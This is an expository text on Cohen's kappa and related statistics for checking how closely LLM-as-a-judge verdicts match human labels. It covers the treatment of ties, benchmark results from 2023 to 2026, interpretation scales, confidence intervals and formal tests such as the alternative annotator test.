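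Weighted kappa keeps all the pairs and, like Krippendorff's alpha, can count it as a partial disagreement when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a weighted version when a judge's possible verdicts have a natural order, because ordinary kappa treats neighboring and opposite verdicts as equal disagreements. With linear weights, a tie against a win counts as half an agreement.

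In the 100-pair table, there are 67 full matches, 22 pairs on which only one rater called a tie, and 11 on which the raters chose opposite answers. The weighted observed agreement is

(67 + ½ × 22) / 100 = 0.78

Chance agreement needs the same half points. The probability that exactly one rater calls a tie by chance is 0.20 × 0.88 + 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.272, so the weighted chance agreement is

0.376 + ½ × 0.272 = 0.512

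and

weighted κ = (0.78 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.55

A judge that called every pair a tie would have a kappa of 0, even though the half points would give it a weighted agreement of 0.60 with this person. Weighted kappa penalizes a judge that never declares a tie less than ordinary kappa does. If ties make up a share t of the labels, the rest are split evenly between the two answers, and the judge is right on every pair that isn't a tie, its highest possible weighted kappa is 1 − t. On LLMEval², where 19% of pairs are ties, that is 0.81, compared with 0.68 for ordinary kappa.

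Quadratic weights, another common scheme, give three quarters of a point when one rater records a tie and the other picks a winner, which raises kappa in the example to 0.61. This partial credit makes sense if the judge rated the two answers about equal, but less sense if it strongly preferred whichever answer came first and a script recorded the conflicting verdicts as a tie.

### How often judges and people call ties

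These rules matter more when a judge and people declare ties at different rates, as they often do. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), a study of ten Indian languages, found that GPT-4 declared fewer ties than people did. The difference was especially clear on pairs where people had labelled both answers as containing made-up information. GPT-4 picked a winner on 87% of these pairs, and people on 53%. Watts and colleagues suggest that a confidently presented falsehood could mislead the judge. Answer order probably wasn't the cause, since GPT-4 kept its verdict on more than 90% of the pairs it judged again with the answers swapped.

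The gap was larger in a later study of Search Arena, a website where people compare chatbots that can search the web. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of answers to about 5,100 single-turn queries, with each pair shown in a single random order. GPT-4.1 called 4.25% of the pairs ties, while people called 20.5% ties and rated both answers bad in another 11.4%.

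Some of this gap may come from the instructions. People had a separate option for two bad answers. The judge had only one tie option, and its instructions were to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Two bad but different answers didn't fit that description.

The published counts are enough to estimate how the tie rule changes the score here. GPT-4.1 chose the same answer as the voter on 2,298 queries and the other answer on 1,102. On these queries alone, agreement is 68% and kappa is about 0.35. When all queries are included and "both bad" counts as a tie, agreement falls to about 48% and kappa to about 0.21, assuming GPT-4.1 chose each side about equally often.

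Changing the prompt can push a judge towards too many ties instead. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favoured answers with citations even when the citations added nothing. Increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations reduced this bias, but also led judges to call ties on pairs that differed in quality. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one left out a step in the reasoning, and two human labellers independently preferred the complete answer in 91. Some of the stricter prompts turned the judges' decisions on such pairs into ties, although they still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was wrong.

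Zhao and colleagues conclude that a judge's tie can mean three things: the answers are equivalent, the difference is too small for people to agree on, or the judge missed a difference that people can see. Only the last is clearly a fault. Human ties can be ambiguous too. Watts and colleagues recorded a tie whenever their three labellers gave three different labels, so some of their reference ties mean that people disagreed, not that they found the answers equal.

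A paper therefore needs to explain where its ties came from and whether it counted them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, reports each judge's tie rate next to its agreement figures, because differences in tie use affect both raw agreement and kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the full table of counts, which lets a reader recalculate kappa with or without ties, or with different weights. The reader also needs the verdicts from each answer order to separate the judge's own ties from cases where its two verdicts conflicted.

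## How closely do judges match people?

How closely a judge matches people depends on the task at least as much as on the model. In tests published in 2026, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.46 on one set of labels and 0.88 on another. Judges have improved since 2023, but some benchmarks show this clearly and others hardly at all.

### The first results, from 2023

The earliest kappas for pairwise judges are now out of date, though later work still uses the methods behind them. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on FairEval's 80 pairs with the prompt that was then standard, and found a raw agreement with people of 52.7% and a kappa of 0.24. ChatGPT had a raw agreement of 44.4% and a kappa of 0.06. ChatGPT's figures imply a chance agreement of about 41%, so it did little better than if its verdicts had been randomly reassigned among the pairs.

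Wang and colleagues tried three corrections. One was to ask for the explanation before the scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them. They also ran this prompt several times and averaged the scores. Another was to average the scores over both orders of the answers.

The last correction was to pass the most doubtful pairs to people. With three runs in each order, every pair has six verdicts. If p is the share of the six that give a particular result (a win for one answer, a win for the other, or a tie), the inconsistency of the judge on that pair is the entropy

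H = −Σ p log p

The entropy H is 0 when all six verdicts agree, 0.69 when they split three to three, and 1.10 when each of three verdicts appears twice. A judge that always prefers the first answer splits three to three, so H also rises when the order of the answers decides the verdict. People then labelled the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy, or 16 of the 80.

| Method | GPT-4: raw agreement | GPT-4: kappa | ChatGPT: raw agreement | ChatGPT: kappa |
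|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one order | 52.7% | 0.24 | 44.4% | 0.06 |
| Explanation first, one run | 56.5% | 0.29 | 52.6% | 0.23 |
| Explanation first, three runs | 58.7% | 0.30 | 53.2% | 0.24 |
| Explanation first, six runs in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | 55.6% | 0.27 |
| Explanation first, three runs in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| The same, with people labelling 16 pairs | 73.8% | 0.56 | 71.3% | 0.52 |

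Asking for the explanation first helped ChatGPT most, raising its kappa from 0.06 to 0.23. Averaging over both orders helped less than one might expect from the judges' high conflict rates. Compared with six runs in one order, which cost the same, using both orders raised GPT-4's raw agreement by 1.6 percentage points, or between one and two pairs out of 80, and ChatGPT's by about three points. GPT-4's total improvement in kappa, from 0.24 to 0.37, amounts to agreeing with people on about eight more pairs.

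The jump to 0.56 is different because people supplied some of the answers. They labelled the 16 pairs by majority vote, the same way the researchers had made the reference labels, so those pairs matched automatically. GPT-4's 73.8% is 59 of the 80 pairs, but GPT-4 itself matched only 43 of the other 64, or 67%. It had matched 50 of the 80 before people labelled any, so it must have been right on only seven of the 16 pairs that went to them.

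Some of this gain would have come from sending any 16 pairs to people. If the researchers had picked the pairs at random, GPT-4 would have matched about 40 of the remaining 64, for a total of 56. Choosing the inconsistent pairs added about three more matches. Entropy is therefore useful for finding the pairs a judge needs help with, at least on this small set, but 0.56 is the combined result of GPT-4 and three people. It is slightly higher than the 0.54 that the labellers averaged against their own majority, and both numbers are raised by human votes that also went into the reference labels.

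### Two layers of judges

Later in 2023, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve a weak judge by giving it several roles. Their system, WideDeep, first prompts the model to list the qualities that matter for comparing the two answers. For a programming question it might list correctness and efficiency, and for a story, coherence and character. Each quality is assigned to a separate judge, with the same model playing every judge.

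The judges work in two layers. In the first, each judge scores both answers out of ten from its own point of view and explains the scores. In the second, each judge reads all the first-layer evaluations, including its own, and scores the answers again, considering all the listed qualities. The system then averages the scores or takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues compare the process to academic peer review, in which referees write separate reports before discussing them.

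They used GPT-3.5 for all the roles and compared the result with Wang and colleagues' method on the same model. These are the figures for a vote over both layers:

| Benchmark | Raw agreement, earlier method | Raw agreement, WideDeep | Kappa, earlier method | Kappa, WideDeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | 58.7% | 61.9% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| PandaLM | 71.5% | 75.7% | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLMEval² | 57.4% | 60.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |

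The gains are consistent but small. GPT-4 reached 0.37 on FairEval with the simpler method, so switching to a stronger model helped slightly more than organising a weaker one into a panel.

The researchers tested where the gains came from on a sample of 300 pairs from LLMEval². A single judge matched 60.3% of the labels, one layer with as many roles as the model proposed matched 63.0%, and two layers matched 65.7%. Adding a third layer lowered the figure to 65.0%. Removing the roles from the two-layer version lowered it to 64.0%, a loss of five pairs. Differences this small on 300 pairs could easily be due to chance. The gains are also likely to be limited because all the judges are copies of one model and probably make many of the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

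The paper's most striking claim is that WideDeep reaches "93% agreement level among humans". This comes from a separate test on Chinese models' answers, with GPT-4 playing the roles. WideDeep matched 74% of the human labels there, and people agreed with one another 80% of the time:

0.74 / 0.80 = 0.925

So the 93% is a ratio of two agreement rates. The judge and people agreed on 74% of answers, which is 19 points lower. Plain GPT-4, which agreed with people on 67%, would score 84% on the same scale.

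Dividing percentages also counts agreement that would occur by chance. WideDeep's kappa in this test was 0.597, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.36. If chance agreement between people was similar, their 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69, and WideDeep's kappa is 87% of that.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated how many verdicts people would have to check to raise the accuracy from 74% to 80%. If a share c of the verdicts is checked and every mistake among them corrected, then

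0.74 + c × (1 − 0.74) = 0.80

which gives c = 23%. This assumes that the checkers are always right, but the target of 80% comes from how often people disagree. If the checkers replaced each verdict with their own label and were right only 80% of the time, they would have to go through every verdict to reach the target.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

The broadest recent comparison is by Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They used 2,391 human comparisons from MT-Bench, along with the JudgeBench and RewardBench pairs. Every judge received the same pairwise prompt and ran at the lowest randomness setting.

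Kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. The table shows nine of the judges, with their rank among the 21 after each kappa:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.545 (13th) | 0.826 (12th) |
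| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7th) | 0.606 (9th) | 0.879 (5th) |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 (12th) | 0.687 (6th) | 0.880 (3rd) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18th) | 0.289 (19th) | 0.616 (21st) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21st) | 0.372 (16th) | 0.798 (15th) |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, ranks 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranks 12 places higher. A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench rank would pick Llama over MiniMax, although Llama performs close to chance on JudgeBench.

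In the full list of ranks, most of this instability involves MT-Bench. The judges rank in nearly the same order on JudgeBench and RewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.89. MT-Bench's rank correlation with each is only about 0.50.

Two things probably explain why Llama ranks higher on MT-Bench than on JudgeBench. First, the kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that small differences move a judge many places. Llama's lead over the judge in 15th place is only 0.03, about the margin of error for a single kappa on a set this size. Second, MT-Bench tests preferences and JudgeBench tests correctness, and Llama may be reasonably good at predicting which answer people like but poor at finding mistakes. The first reason could explain why Llama is fifth rather than 15th on MT-Bench, but not why it does so badly on JudgeBench, where its kappa is 0.43 below MiniMax's.

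The test conditions probably affected the ranks too. To make the judges comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering. Their list of settings shows no such limit for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, both reasoning models that rank much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-5.4 had its reasoning switched off and might well have beaten them with it on. The figures are a fair guide to how these models judge when they answer quickly, but probably underestimate what several of them can do on hard questions.

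### Does raw agreement overstate kappa by 34 to 41 points?

Norman and colleagues found that every judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. They call this difference "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They argue that chance agreement is about one third with three balanced labels, so raw agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

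The formula for kappa gives a different result. With a chance agreement of one third, a raw agreement of 85% becomes

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

A kappa of 0.48 would need a raw agreement of only

pₒ = 0.33 + 0.48 × 0.67 = 0.65

Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 can describe the same pairs only if chance agreement is 0.71. The judge and the labellers would then both have to give one particular label to more than four fifths of the pairs, so the set would be far from balanced.

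The two numbers seem to differ because they cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues define their raw figure to exclude pairs that people called ties. In their appendix, they state that they calculated kappa with the standard formula for two raters, mention no such exclusion, and list the MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie. Kappa therefore appears to include ties.

Their results allow a check. A judge that never declares a tie can have a kappa of at most (1 − t) / (1 + t) when people call a share t of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly. If the judge is right on only a share r of the other pairs, kappa becomes

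κ = (1 − t)(2r − 1) / (1 + t)

If 22% of the labels are ties, this formula predicts a kappa of 0.439 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose raw agreement without ties was 84.3%. The reported kappa is 0.440. For GPT-4o-mini, the formula predicts 0.395 and the reported kappa is 0.396. The 22% is an estimate chosen to fit, but the same estimate closely fits both judges. The other 19 judges have kappas above the prediction by at most 0.065, which would happen if they correctly identified some ties.

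The 21 judges had an average raw agreement of 83% with ties excluded and an average reported kappa of 0.44, a gap of 39 points. If kappa also excluded ties, it would be 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.66. So about 17 points of the gap come from the ordinary correction for chance, and the other 22 come from including ties in kappa but not in raw agreement.

The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this to the balance of the labels, but a simpler explanation fits better. When there are two equally common labels, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is

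pₒ − (2pₒ − 1) = 1 − pₒ

This is the judge's error rate, which averaged 21% on JudgeBench pairs and 9% on RewardBench pairs and accounts for most of both gaps.

The remaining discrepancy may come from the judges' own ties. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% against 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 against 0.875). With evenly split labels, 96.4% agreement would give a kappa of 0.93 if both figures covered the same verdicts. The figures would fit if a judge's tie counts as a mistake in kappa but is left out of raw agreement. In that case, Gemini called about 5% of the pairs ties and Opus about 2%, and Opus ranks first because it gave a definite verdict more often.

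The advice to report kappa still holds, because a headline figure of 85% makes judges look better than they are on MT-Bench. But it is fairer to compare a kappa of 0.48 with the raw agreement including ties, which is roughly 65% to 70%.

### Judges and people on MT-Bench

Modern judges' results on MT-Bench look less poor when ties are included. If chance agreement is one third, the 63% and 67% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between two people corresponds to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50. Most of the 21 judges from 2026 have kappas close to this range, and the best is slightly above it.

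On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time in 2023, which converts to a kappa of about 0.49, as high as Claude Opus 4.6's three years later. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 figure counts conflicts as ties and the exact label shares could move each kappa by a few hundredths. But it suggests that MT-Bench has had little room to show progress, because people disagree with each other so often. On JudgeBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa is 0.88, far above GPT-4o's 0.31.

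### Newer judges and other tasks

Many of the kappas published later in 2026 come from tasks where the judge checks one answer against written criteria, and these kappas tend to be high. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 decided whether an AI agent had met each requirement of a task. It agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted answers from four models into three grades, and its kappa with human annotators was between 0.82 and 0.88. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 with legal experts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.72 for GPT-5.4.

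The legal benchmark uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, despite a slightly lower kappa, because GPT-5.4's mistakes were more evenly split between wrongly passing and wrongly failing an answer. Gemini wrongly failed answers about three times as often as it wrongly passed them. An answer must meet every criterion to pass, so a judge that is too strict on single criteria can make the overall pass rate much too low.

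Agreement is lower when people have to say what they prefer. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested judges on suggested improvements to user interfaces. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human votes and GPT-5.5 had 0.59, while the human experts averaged 0.72 with one another. The paper reports the judges' scores as 67% and 82% of the human level. WideDeep's 93% is the same kind of ratio, but these percentages are based on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They still compare a judge's agreement with a majority to one expert's agreement with another, and a majority is usually easier to match than an individual.

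GPT-5.4's results on five tasks show how much the kappa of a single model can vary:

| Task | What the judge decides | GPT-5.4's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Which of two answers is the preferred or correct one | 0.88 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | Whether an answer meets a written criterion | 0.72 |
| JudgeBench | Which of two answers is correct | 0.61 |
| Interface suggestions | Whether people would favour a suggestion | 0.48 |
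| MT-Bench | Which of two answers people prefer, or a tie | 0.46 |

Prompts and reasoning settings differed between studies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. But the range in the table is much wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 21 judges on MT-Bench.

Some preferences are even harder to predict. In *LLMAdBench*, judges and people compared two copies of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared, and answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more naturally. Eight leading judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched only 44% to 50% of the human labels, with ties counted. If the three labels (either version or a tie) were equally common, a raw agreement of 48% would mean a kappa of about 0.22.

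Part of the problem is that the judges' preferences differed from people's. When the advertisements were marked "sponsored", people somewhat preferred them at the end of the answer, while Claude Opus 4.6 favored the end far more strongly. The benchmark also has only one human label for each question about a pair, so nobody can tell how often two people would have agreed. Some of the human labels were still predictable. After training on other people's choices from the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched 51% of them when the advertisements were marked "sponsored" and 56% when they weren't, which was better than any of the eight larger judges.

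*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) also found weak agreement between judges and people when comparing replies to hateful messages. The highest kappa was 0.245, for judging which reply was more coherent. For judging which was more suitable, the best judge reached only 0.035 when comparing replies within the same instance. The judges were older open models such as Qwen 2.5 72B, so current models might do better. But the difference between the two questions is consistent with the other studies, where people and judges agree less when the criterion leaves more to personal opinion.

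High agreement can also come from how researchers make the labels. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct. The judges could see the right answer and averaged 96.5% accuracy. But the researchers used the judges' majority verdict as the label whenever at least 90% of the 60 model and prompt combinations agreed, and decided the other 47 cases by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 questions, so every judge was right on those by definition. With this much agreement, the labelling rule alone guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90%.

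Their tests on single sentences have independent human labels. Between 10 and 15 people rated how positive or toxic each sentence was on a seven-point scale. The judges' average rating was usually within about a tenth of a point of the human average. They were further off on individual sentences, especially for toxicity, where people also agreed less with one another.

Researchers don't check most judges against human judgment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on language generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it this way. The published kappas therefore cover a small and probably unrepresentative share of the judges in use.

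## What kappa is high enough to trust a judge?

Papers often attach a word to a kappa, such as "substantial". The words usually come from a scale that Landis and Koch (1977) proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. A later scale, by McHugh (2012) in *Interrater Reliability*, is stricter:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh | A judge in this range |
|---|---|---|---|
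| Below 0 | Poor | None | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None | ChatGPT on FairEval, 0.06 |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal | GPT-4 on FairEval, 0.37 |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak | Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench, 0.49 |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate | GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, 0.61 |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong | Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, 0.88 |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | – |

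McHugh's boundaries are a hundredth lower in places, so a kappa of exactly 0.60 counts as moderate rather than weak.

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary". They wanted labels for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients' records by how likely multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists chose the same one of four categories for 64 of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 33 of 69 in New Orleans. Kappa is 0.21 for Winnipeg and 0.30 for New Orleans. Both values count as "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, although the neurologists disagreed about more than half the patients in each city.

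McHugh, writing for clinical laboratories and health researchers, considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate. Part of the argument is that 61% agreement would leave almost 40% of the data faulty, but this mistakes a kappa of 0.61 for 61% agreement. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.61 means that the raters agree on about 80% of items. McHugh reports that many texts recommend at least 80% agreement, so the cut-off is still reasonable for data of that kind.

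Bland points out that what counts as good agreement depends on the use. Scattered mistakes that average out in a ranking of models would be unacceptable if each verdict decided something by itself.

Fixed grades are also a problem because kappa depends on the labels as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two raters each give the right label 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. With two equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49. With three, it is 0.60, because chance agreement falls from one half to one third. With two labels, one of which is right for 90% of the items, it is 0.26. The raters' skill is the same throughout, but their grade on Landis and Koch's scale is moderate in the first two cases and fair in the third.

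How high kappa needs to be also depends on how reliable the labels are. Claude Opus 4.6 has a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, which is about as well as two people agree with each other there. GPT-4.1 has the same kappa on JudgeBench, but every pair in that benchmark has one correct answer, so the judge is wrong on about a quarter of them.

### Using people as the standard

The main alternative to a fixed cut-off is to measure how well people agree with one another on the same items, and compare the judge with that. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of how chatbots behave in personal conversations. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, makes a yes-or-no decision about whether a single reply breaks a particular rule, such as one against unsolicited flattery. The same comparison with human agreement also works for judges that choose between two answers.

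In a study by Huang and colleagues, six people worked in three pairs to label 90 replies, with a different 30 for each pair. Members of a pair agreed on 88.9% of replies, with a kappa of 0.76 across all three pairs. The judge agreed with individual labellers 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The researchers concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as people were with each other.

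A second study, which used 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, complicates this conclusion. Kappa between people was 0.73, while kappa with people was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. Results also varied by rule. On flattery, kappa was 0.76 between people but 0.44 between people and Claude Opus 4.6. On whether a chatbot was imitating human speech, the judge's kappa with people was 0.65, higher than the 0.47 between people. The figures for each rule are rough because they come from only 20 replies, but they show that a judge can look close to human overall and still be poor at one part of the task.

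Comparing judge–human kappa with human–human kappa is fair only if the judge and the people label the same items. If researchers collect second human labels only for difficult pairs, human–human kappa will be too low, and the judge will look better than it is. Researchers also need to use the same statistic for both comparisons and treat ties the same way.

If each person's labels are compared with those of one other person, the judge's labels should also be compared with those of individuals, because a majority is easier to match. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its judges with the majority label of five experts and found kappas between 0.77 and 0.84. The paper notes that these values fell within the range of kappas between pairs of experts, but the judges had the easier comparison.

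A judge can agree more easily with a majority vote than with one person. Suppose the judge and each person are right 85% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two labels are equally common. The judge's kappa with any one person is 0.49, the same as between two people. The majority of five people is right 97% of the time, so the judge agrees with the majority on 83% of items, for a kappa of 0.66. A reader who compared 0.66 with the human figure of 0.49 would wrongly conclude that the judge was better than a person.

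Comparing each person with a majority that includes their own vote, as with the FairEval labellers, makes the judge look worse. A fair test compares both the judge and one person with the majority of the other people.

### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from a sample of pairs would come out differently on another sample. Its standard error, which measures how much it typically varies, is approximately

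SE ≈ √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

where n is the number of pairs. The numerator is the usual standard error of a percentage. Dividing by 1 − pₑ converts it to the kappa scale. About 95% of the time, the interval from 1.96 standard errors below the measured kappa to 1.96 above it will contain the value that an unlimited supply of similar pairs would give.

GPT-4's best result on FairEval without human help was a kappa of 0.37, with a raw agreement of 0.625 on 80 pairs. Chance agreement was about 0.405, so

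SE ≈ √(0.625 × 0.375 / 80) / 0.595 = 0.054 / 0.595 = 0.091

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.55. Landis and Koch's grade for GPT-4 could therefore be anything from slight to moderate. On LLMEval², the WideDeep system had a slightly lower kappa of 0.34, but with 2,553 pairs the margin is only about 0.03 either way.

To halve the margin, researchers need four times as many pairs. These are the margins for a kappa of 0.60 with two equally common labels:

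| Pairs | 95% margin | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.29 | 0.31 to 0.89 |
| 80 | ±0.18 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| 350 | ±0.08 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| 1,000 | ±0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 2,500 | ±0.03 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

McHugh suggests at least 30 comparisons as a rule of thumb, but 30 is too few to distinguish fair agreement from almost perfect agreement. In *Eudaimonia*, the judge's kappa with individual labellers ranged from 0.43 to 0.86 on 30 replies each, and some of that spread is probably due to chance.

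The kappa of 0.76 between people in *Eudaimonia* also has a margin of error, about 0.14, because it comes from 90 replies. The judge's shortfall of 0.05 is well within that margin, so the first study can't show whether the judge matches people or falls noticeably short of them. GPT-5.4's shortfall of 0.29 in the second study is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

### Comparing two judges

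When two judges label the same pairs, checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. Both judges tend to fail on hard pairs and succeed on easy ones, so a sample with many hard pairs lowers both scores but may hardly change the difference between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by looking at the pairs on which exactly one judge was right.

Suppose judge A is right on 280 of 350 pairs and judge B is right on 266. With two equally common labels and no ties, their kappas are 0.60 and 0.52. If the results are treated as if they came from separate sets of pairs, the difference of 0.08 has a margin of error of 0.12, so it could easily be chance. If only A was right on 22 pairs and only B on 8, the margin shrinks to 0.06, and the evidence favours A. If those counts were 57 and 43, the kappas would be the same but the margin would be about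 0.11. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper publishes only the two kappas.

Bootstrapping also gives an interval for the difference between two judges' kappas when there are ties or uneven labels. The researcher draws pairs at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each pair keeps its reference label and both judges' verdicts. The researcher computes the difference between the two kappas on this sample, repeats the whole process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

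On many benchmarks, resampling should draw whole prompts, because pairs built on the same prompt, like those from MT-Bench's 80 questions, aren't independent tests. Rao and Callison-Burch discuss the same problem for judges that check several criteria on each answer. One mistake can affect several criteria, so resampling single decisions understates the uncertainty. They recommend resampling whole items, each with all its decisions.

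Even a weak correlation between errors on the same prompt can make kappa much less precise. If each prompt has m verdicts and the correlation is r, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)r). Norman and colleagues used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, or about 30 per prompt. A correlation of just 0.05 would widen the margin of error on each kappa from about 0.03 to nearly 0.05, which is more than a third of the gap between their best and worst judges on that benchmark.

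### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a formal test. They ask whether the judge represents a group of labellers about as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three people, and they suggest that 50 to 100 items are often enough. It works as follows:

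1. Leave out one labeller.
2. For each item that person labelled, find the share of the remaining labellers who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the left-out person.
3. Let ρ(judge) be the proportion of items on which the judge's share is at least as high as the person's, and ρ(person) the proportion on which the person's is at least as high as the judge's. A draw counts towards both.
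4. Test whether ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every labeller, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

If three people label a pair A, A and B and the judge chooses A, the judge ties with each person who chose A because they gave the same label. When the test leaves out the person who chose B, the judge wins because the other two people both chose A.

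Step 4 uses a paired t-test. Let d̄ be ρ(person) − ρ(judge), and let s be the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. Then

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and a large negative value favours the judge. Suppose that, over 100 items, the left-out person does better on 15, the judge does better on 10, and they draw on 75. Then ρ(person) is 0.90, ρ(judge) is 0.85, d̄ is 0.05 and s is about 0.5. With ε at 0.2, t is −3 and the judge succeeds against this person. With ε at 0.1, t is −1 and it doesn't.

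The judge in this example did slightly worse than the person and could still pass. Passing therefore shows that a judge is unlikely to be worse than a typical labeller by more than ε. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the labellers are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers because, they argue, replacing an expert saves more. On their ten datasets, nearly all the models they examined passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

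Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on 120 MT-Bench pairs, with ε at 0.2. None succeeded against any of the three labellers. GPT-4o, the best of them, matched the majority label on 68% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other on 66%. Comparing those percentages alone would have put GPT-4o at human level. Most pairs had only two human labels, so after leaving out one person, the test usually compared the judge with a single other person. Calderon's team warns that when people disagree this much, the results vary so widely from item to item that a judge is unlikely to pass. A judge can therefore fail because the instructions are unclear or the task is subjective, as well as because the judge is weak.

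The basic test also doesn't correct for chance agreement. In one dataset, people rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5 and gave 89% of them a 5. Mistral-7B was the only model that gave similarly lopsided ratings and the only one that passed on consistency, although its ratings across the whole dataset hardly correlated with people's. A judge that gave every summary a 5 could also have passed. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates like this.

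### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses kappa directly. Each judge is given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and scores the model's answer for accuracy instead of comparing a pair of answers. Three people scored the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

A judge must first have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, which 36 of the 54 models did. The researchers then compute its kappa with each of the three people and average the results. They compare this average with the three kappas between the people, which have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

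z = (κ(judge) − μ) / σ

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, because it agrees with people about as much as people agree with each other, and "super-consistent" if its z is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent. Several well-known models, including GPT-4o, scored below −1.

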